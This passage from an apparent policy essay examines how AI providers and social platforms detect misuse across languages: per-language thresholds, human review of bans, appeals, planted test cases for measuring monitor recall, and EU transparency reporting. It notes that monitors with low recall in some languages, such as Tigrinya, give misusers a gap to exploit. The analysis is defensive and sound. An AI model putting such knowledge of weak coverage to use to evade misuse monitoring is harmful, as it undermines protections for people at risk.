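A provider has little choice where the law requires a block, but elsewhere it could admit known newsrooms, hospitals and human rights groups individually, and let staff of such organisations keep access when they travel. It should also publish its reason for excluding each country, because a legal ban, a security concern and a lack of commercial interest call for different remedies.

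### One threshold for every language

A company can quickly respond to complaints about wrongful removals by raising its removal threshold, or to complaints about missed threats by lowering it. If the same threshold applies to every language, either change helps some people and harms others.

In an invented example, a classifier checks 100,000 messages in each of two languages, and 100 messages in each language break the rules. In language A, it gives high scores too easily because it was trained on the judgments of reviewers who misread the dialect. In language B, it gives low scores to nearly everything because it was trained on few examples.

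| Threshold | A: violations caught | A: permitted messages flagged | B: violations caught | B: permitted messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 for both | 95 | 2,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 for both | 80 | 400 | 15 | 5 |
| 80 for A, 60 for B | 80 | 400 | 50 | 50 |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 80 spares 1,600 innocent messages in A and 45 in B. It also lets through 15 more violations in A and 35 more in B. Speakers of A benefit most, while the people whom speakers of B threaten are harmed most. Lowering the threshold back to 60 reverses these effects. Averages across both languages would not show who benefits and who is harmed.

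Separate thresholds do better than a threshold of 80 for both languages. They catch 35 more violations and flag 45 more permitted messages. Different thresholds can treat the languages equally, because a score of 80 doesn't mean the same thing in both. Equal treatment would mean similar error rates, which a company has to measure in each language.

Changing the threshold won't help if the classifier gives a harmful and a harmless message the same score. Sabadin and colleagues print pairs of sentences from a public test in which one sentence uses "queer" as an insult and the other is about fighting for queer rights. A system that reacts to the word alone has to flag both or neither, and flagging both silences the people the insult is aimed at. Such cases need a better classifier or a reader who understands the sentence.

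### Checks before and after a ban

Before a provider bans someone over the content of their conversations, a second person who knows the language and the conflict should read the evidence without seeing the first reader's verdict. If a delay could put someone in danger, the provider can suspend the account first and have the second person read the evidence within a day.

A second reader is needed before a provider closes an account with an ordinary history because of what somebody wrote, especially in a language its software handles badly. Most fake accounts registered in bulk don't need one. No provider could review every ban this way. At five minutes each, the 11.4 million bans Anthropic made in six months would take 950,000 hours, the work of more than 1,000 people.

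A second reviewer can also wrongly clear a user. A lawsuit described in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* alleges that OpenAI's software closed a man's account in August 2025 over "Mass Casualty Weapons". According to the complaint, a member of the safety team decided the next day that this was a mistake, although the man's chats named people he was targeting. When a reviewer and the software disagree about a possible threat to life, another person should decide whether to reopen the account.

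The user then needs a reason specific enough to answer. "You violated our usage policy" gives the lawyer with the witness statements nothing to appeal against. A notice with the rule and the date of the conversation would let her explain the case she was working on. Providers can identify the conversation without revealing what drew attention to it, which should ease any worry about teaching misusers to avoid detection. In rare cases, such as a state's covert operation, they can withhold the detail. BSR recommended that Meta give more specific reasons, partly so that users could appeal properly, but Meta dropped the work because it had other priorities.

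Providers should give reasons and handle appeals in the user's language. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* appeared in English to a reader who had chosen Malay, with a note that no Malay version was available yet. An older version of Anthropic's help centre offered 12 languages, but not Arabic, Hebrew, Burmese or Amharic. Both companies sell models that translate well into many more languages, so they could translate every notice and appeal at almost no cost. They could also have someone who speaks the language check the translation before refusing an appeal that depends on what a phrase meant.

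Someone who took no part in the ban should read the appeal. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in six months. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take about 110 people, which a company of its size can afford. A successful appeal should reopen the account, remove any penalty and correct the label that the classifier will learn from. If the label isn't corrected, the mistake can go back into the training data, as BSR suspected had happened with Palestinian Arabic.

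Platforms also need to preserve evidence that they remove by mistake. A platform that removes a photograph of a killing from public view can keep a sealed copy for victims and courts. Meta told BSR in 2022 that it was still weighing this against its privacy and legal obligations. Those obligations matter because the photograph may show people who never agreed to appear in it, so someone outside the moderation team should control access to the copy and record who requests it.

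An AI provider usually holds the user's own working material, so a lawyer banned by mistake may lose her sorted witness statements along with her account. Banned users should be able to download what they uploaded and wrote, except for dangerous or illegal material. Even if the provider normally deletes records after 30 days, it should keep the disputed conversation and the reviewers' reasons until the appeal period ends or, if the user appeals, until the appeal is decided.

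## Measuring coverage and reporting it

Users banned by mistake can complain, but often nobody tells a company about a threat it missed, and its records look the same as if there had been no threat. Facebook's regular enforcement report in 2018 gave only worldwide totals. The company separately disclosed that it had acted on about 64,000 items of hate speech in Myanmar in the third quarter, a small fraction of a worldwide total in the millions. It could have stopped its work there without much change in the published total.

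A breakdown by country would have shown a stoppage, but not how much hate speech Facebook missed. To learn that, a company has to search the content its systems didn't flag.

### Estimating what the systems missed

The simplest method is to read a random sample. Suppose 300,000 accounts use a model in some language and the monitor has flagged none of them. Reviewers who know the language read the recent activity of 300 randomly chosen accounts and find no misuse. If 1% of all the accounts were misused, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. By the usual statistical convention, the company can therefore rule out only rates above about 1%, or 3,000 accounts. To bring that limit down to 300 accounts, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 and find them all clean, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each.

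Sampling works for common misuse, such as scams, but poorly for rare and grave misuse. If three of the 300,000 accounts belonged to a cell building missiles, a sample of 300 would have about three chances in a thousand of including one. Even then, the reviewer might see only ordinary flight software. Sampling also means reading the private conversations of people nobody suspects. A provider can have a model read the sample first and pass only the doubtful accounts to reviewers, but the estimate then depends on how well the model knows the language, which is part of what the provider is trying to find out.

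A company can also plant misuse and count how much of it the monitoring system catches. Speakers of the language write test cases and enter them from ordinary-looking accounts without telling the reviewers. If the system catches 24 of 30, its recall is 80%, but 30 cases give only a rough estimate. The 95% interval, the range of true recall values reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 61% to 92%, so the system might miss anywhere from one case in twelve to nearly four in ten. Testing more cases would narrow the range.

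| Planted cases | Caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 80% | 61% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 300 | 240 | 80% | 75% to 84% |

Thirty cases per language are enough to expose a safeguard that hardly works, but not to rank languages. If the monitor caught 27 of 30 cases in English and 24 of 30 in Amharic, the company could publish rates of 90% and 80%, but the gap would reflect a difference of only three cases.

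Recall on planted cases is probably higher than recall on real misuse, because testers plant only what they can imagine. They should copy some cases from operations that outsiders found first, and spread others over many sessions, as the cell in Yemen spread its work. They should also record how long it took to catch each case. Meareg Amare died 25 days after the first post about him, so a test case that a reviewer first opens after a month shouldn't count as a success.

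A provider can also use outside tips to estimate what share of operations it detects, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking some fish, releasing them, and checking how many of the next catch are marked. Suppose journalists and other companies report 20 operations to a provider in a year, and its own systems had already found eight of them. If those 20 are a fair sample, the provider finds about 40% of operations. If it found 50 in all, there were perhaps 125. The sample is rarely fair because outsiders mostly notice operations that have an audience, so the estimate is of little use for measuring private misuse such as surveillance.

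### What platforms publish in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report how many people moderate content in each official EU language and what linguistic expertise they have. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the text. These platforms must also report the accuracy of their automated systems in each language. According to the European Commission, the first reports in a common format came out in February 2026 and cover the second half of 2025.

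*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the reports of eight social media services. Only Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 languages.

| Service | Accuracy figures by language | Overall precision | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | All 24 | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | All 24 | 97% | 73% |
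| LinkedIn | Unclear | 98% | 87% |
| X | 7 | 99.8% | 99% |
| TikTok | By country instead | 98% | 94% |
| Snapchat | By country instead | 94% | 95% |
| YouTube (users' posts) | By country instead | 86% | 0.15% |
| Pinterest | None | 96% | 93% |

(For LinkedIn, Trujillo and colleagues say in one place that it covered 22 languages and in another that it reported by country.)

Facebook also reported an overall accuracy of 100%, although its recall was 52%. Both figures can be right. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break the rules. At Facebook's rates, the software would catch 520 of them and wrongly flag about 22 permitted posts. That is about 500 mistakes in a million decisions, or 99.95% accuracy, which rounds to 100%. When violations are rare, almost any system has near-perfect accuracy, even one that flags nothing, so readers need the recall figure to judge how much a platform misses.

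The recall figures are hard to compare. YouTube's recall is almost zero for users' posts and almost 100% for advertisements, which suggests that companies are measuring different things. Trujillo and colleagues trace several such inconsistencies to different readings of the same rule. A company will find many more misses if it searches a random sample of unflagged posts than if it checks only posts that its software or users have already flagged. Facebook's 52% may therefore reflect a more thorough search rather than a worse system.

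The gaps in staffing are larger. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared the number of moderators with the volume of posts in each language, using DSA data from 2023 and 2024. It found that Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic got on average 55% of English's allocation on YouTube and 7.5% on X. X had no moderators for the national languages of about 16 million of its EU users, according to The Media Leader. In the first half of 2024, TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU, with six for Estonian and none dedicated to Irish or Maltese, Euronews (2024) reported.

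Outsiders need a platform's moderator headcount to estimate how much its staff could review. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* used the staffing that Twitter reported for August to October 2023 and assumed that three people review each tweet, at 100 tweets an hour. It estimated that human reviewers would see about 1% of hateful tweets in Spanish and 25% in German. Reviewing 80% of hateful tweets across the eight languages studied would cost about 16.6% of the company's annual revenue.

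Headcounts can also mislead, because a moderator who reads three languages can appear three times, and X listed more moderators proficient in English than it had moderators in total. The law's main gap is that it requires reporting only for the EU's official languages. Arabic, Burmese, Amharic, Tigrinya, Ukrainian and Russian aren't among them, so a platform can comply fully and publish nothing about its coverage of most conflicts in the news.

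### ChatGPT under the same law

On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to come under the stricter tier of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). It had 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. By January 2027, OpenAI must meet extra duties, such as assessing the risks ChatGPT poses to elections, public security and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and classes it as a very large search engine.

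That label affects what OpenAI must report about language coverage. Very large platforms and search engines both have to publish transparency reports, but the paragraph requiring a breakdown by language names only platforms. Under that wording, OpenAI could report on ChatGPT without saying how well it moderates content in Polish. The Commission may read the duty more broadly, and can use its investigative powers to ask for the figures. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many of the questions the decision raises to be answered only through the Commission's supervision over the coming months.

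Outsiders can measure part of a company's coverage without its help. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) describes an audit that put election questions in ten languages to Microsoft's Copilot, which was supposed to block them. Copilot blocked them most consistently in English, while its rate in Dutch, 28%, was among the lowest. Across five languages, it blocked 91% of prompts with keywords about the American election and 71.8% of those about the European one. Only the company, or someone it gives access to, can measure the monitor that flags accounts for review.

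### Duties to report incidents

Some laws also require AI companies to report particular events. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

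These laws probably wouldn't cover most of the misuse in Anthropic's report. The cell in Yemen test-fired a rocket, but Anthropic knows of no weapon in use. The Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic probably breached no EU rule. A provider that stops misuse early often has no harm to report, and harm in a distant war is hard to trace to a model.

Under a broader duty in the DSA, services that host users' content must promptly tell the police or courts when they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This clearly covers a platform that hosts a post containing a threat. It is much less clear whether it covers a private conversation with a chatbot that the Commission has classed as a search engine. None of these duties produces figures by language.

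### What the threat reports leave out

AI providers' threat reports describe individual cases, and Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse". Counting them by country would therefore reflect which cases Anthropic selected as much as where misuse happens. None of the nine influence operations it describes centred on Ethiopia or Myanmar. Readers can't tell whether nobody there misused Claude in this way, whether Anthropic failed to notice, or whether it noticed and left the case out.

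Of the nine cases, two came from outside tips, two from what Anthropic calls internal detections, and five from internal investigations. If Anthropic chose those terms deliberately, automated detection found fewer cases than people following leads did. Anthropic doesn't say what led it to most of its surveillance cases, such as the platform built for Mali's intelligence service.

OpenAI's February 2026 report organises its cases under headings such as actor, behaviour and impact. It gives the origin of an operation and the people it targeted, often with the languages involved, but has no heading for where the lead came from or how long detection took. Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a different kind of document, gives only an average across languages.

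Anthropic doesn't report time to detection either, but it stopped all the operations in its report between December 2025 and August 2026, so we can put rough limits on how long some of them ran. The French advertising agency's false news sites were already coordinating their publishing on 11 September 2025, so the network ran for at least eleven weeks before Anthropic stopped it. A former editor at the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova spread false claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025, and the ban came at least two months after the vote. A group in Russia began building software for a drone swarm in mid-May 2026 and lost access within three and a half months.

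A provider with stored records could report exactly how many days passed between the first prohibited request it can find and the first flag, and between the first flag and the ban. A long first interval means the monitor is weak, while a long second one means there are too few reviewers or nobody can decide on a ban.

### A short scorecard

A provider could report the same five measures every six months.

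| Measure | What to report for each language | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Planted cases caught, the number planted and the 95% interval | Real misusers try things the testers didn't |
| Review time | The median and the slowest tenth, from first flag to a person's decision | Looks good when the monitor flags very little |
| Leads from outside | The share of confirmed operations that outsiders reported first | Rises when reporting gets easier |
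| Overturned bans | Bans reversed, next to total bans and appeals | Falls when people can't appeal in their own language |
| Languages never tested | The name of the language and the number of accounts using it | Shrinks if a single token test counts |

The measures have to appear together. If a language has a median review time of two hours, no overturned bans and no leads from outside, the service could be excellent, or the monitor could be flagging three accounts a year while banned users can't read the appeal form and local groups don't know where to write. Recall on planted cases would show which is true.

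Arabic and French need a finer breakdown because each is used in several conflicts. Facebook's overall Arabic coverage hid its shortage of reviewers from Yemen and Libya, so a provider should report its Arabic coverage by dialect. For French, it could write separate test cases about Congo, Mali and the Central African Republic, since a tester in Paris would miss many of the references in a threat made in Bangui.

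The work involved is modest. Planting 100 cases in each of 50 languages twice a year makes 10,000 cases. At half an hour to write, enter and check each one, that is 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time jobs spread among many part-time speakers of those languages. The cases have to be new each time, because a company that trains its classifier on the test cases will score well but learn nothing from the score.

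### Whether to publish it

The case against publishing the scorecard is that misusers could use it to find where monitoring is weak. If a provider reported recall of 85% in English and 35% in Tigrinya, an operator could write in Tigrinya and translate the results. Publishing recall and the list of untested languages does carry this risk, because misusers can't measure the monitor themselves. Publishing slow review times would help them a little, and publishing the other two measures would hardly help them at all.

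Secrecy does harm too. A group that tracks threats against Tigrayans would watch more closely if it knew that a provider's monitor hardly worked in Tigrinya. Secrecy also lets a company put off repairs. The public learned the seriousness of Facebook's gaps in Arabic and Ethiopia's languages largely because Frances Haugen released internal documents. EU legislators have already weighed this tradeoff for platforms and decided that accuracy by language should be public.

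A provider could remove much of the danger of publishing a poor recall figure by waiting six months, trying to fix the problem in the meantime, and then publishing the figure even if the problem remains. It could also publish bands, such as below 50%, 50% to 80% and above 80%, instead of exact figures. Bands tell a misuser less and are about as precise as a test with 100 cases allows.

An outside auditor with full access could plant its own cases, check the company's arithmetic, and publish whether each language met a minimum, such as the lower end of the interval exceeding 50%. The DSA already requires a yearly independent audit of very large services, including search engines, so ChatGPT will have an auditor of some kind. The audit could still be of little use if the auditor is lenient because the company pays it, or if it has no Tigrinya speakers and so has the same gap as the company.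 An auditor also can't check numbers that don't exist, and BSR found that Meta had no estimate of how common violations were in Israel and Palestine.

The best arrangement would therefore split the scorecard by audience. Providers would publish review times, outside leads and overturned bans in full, but would publish recall only as ranges, after six months. The auditor would get the exact figures and the list of untested languages immediately. Trusted groups that work with the people at risk would get the same information in confidence, because they can start watching for what the monitor misses that same week.
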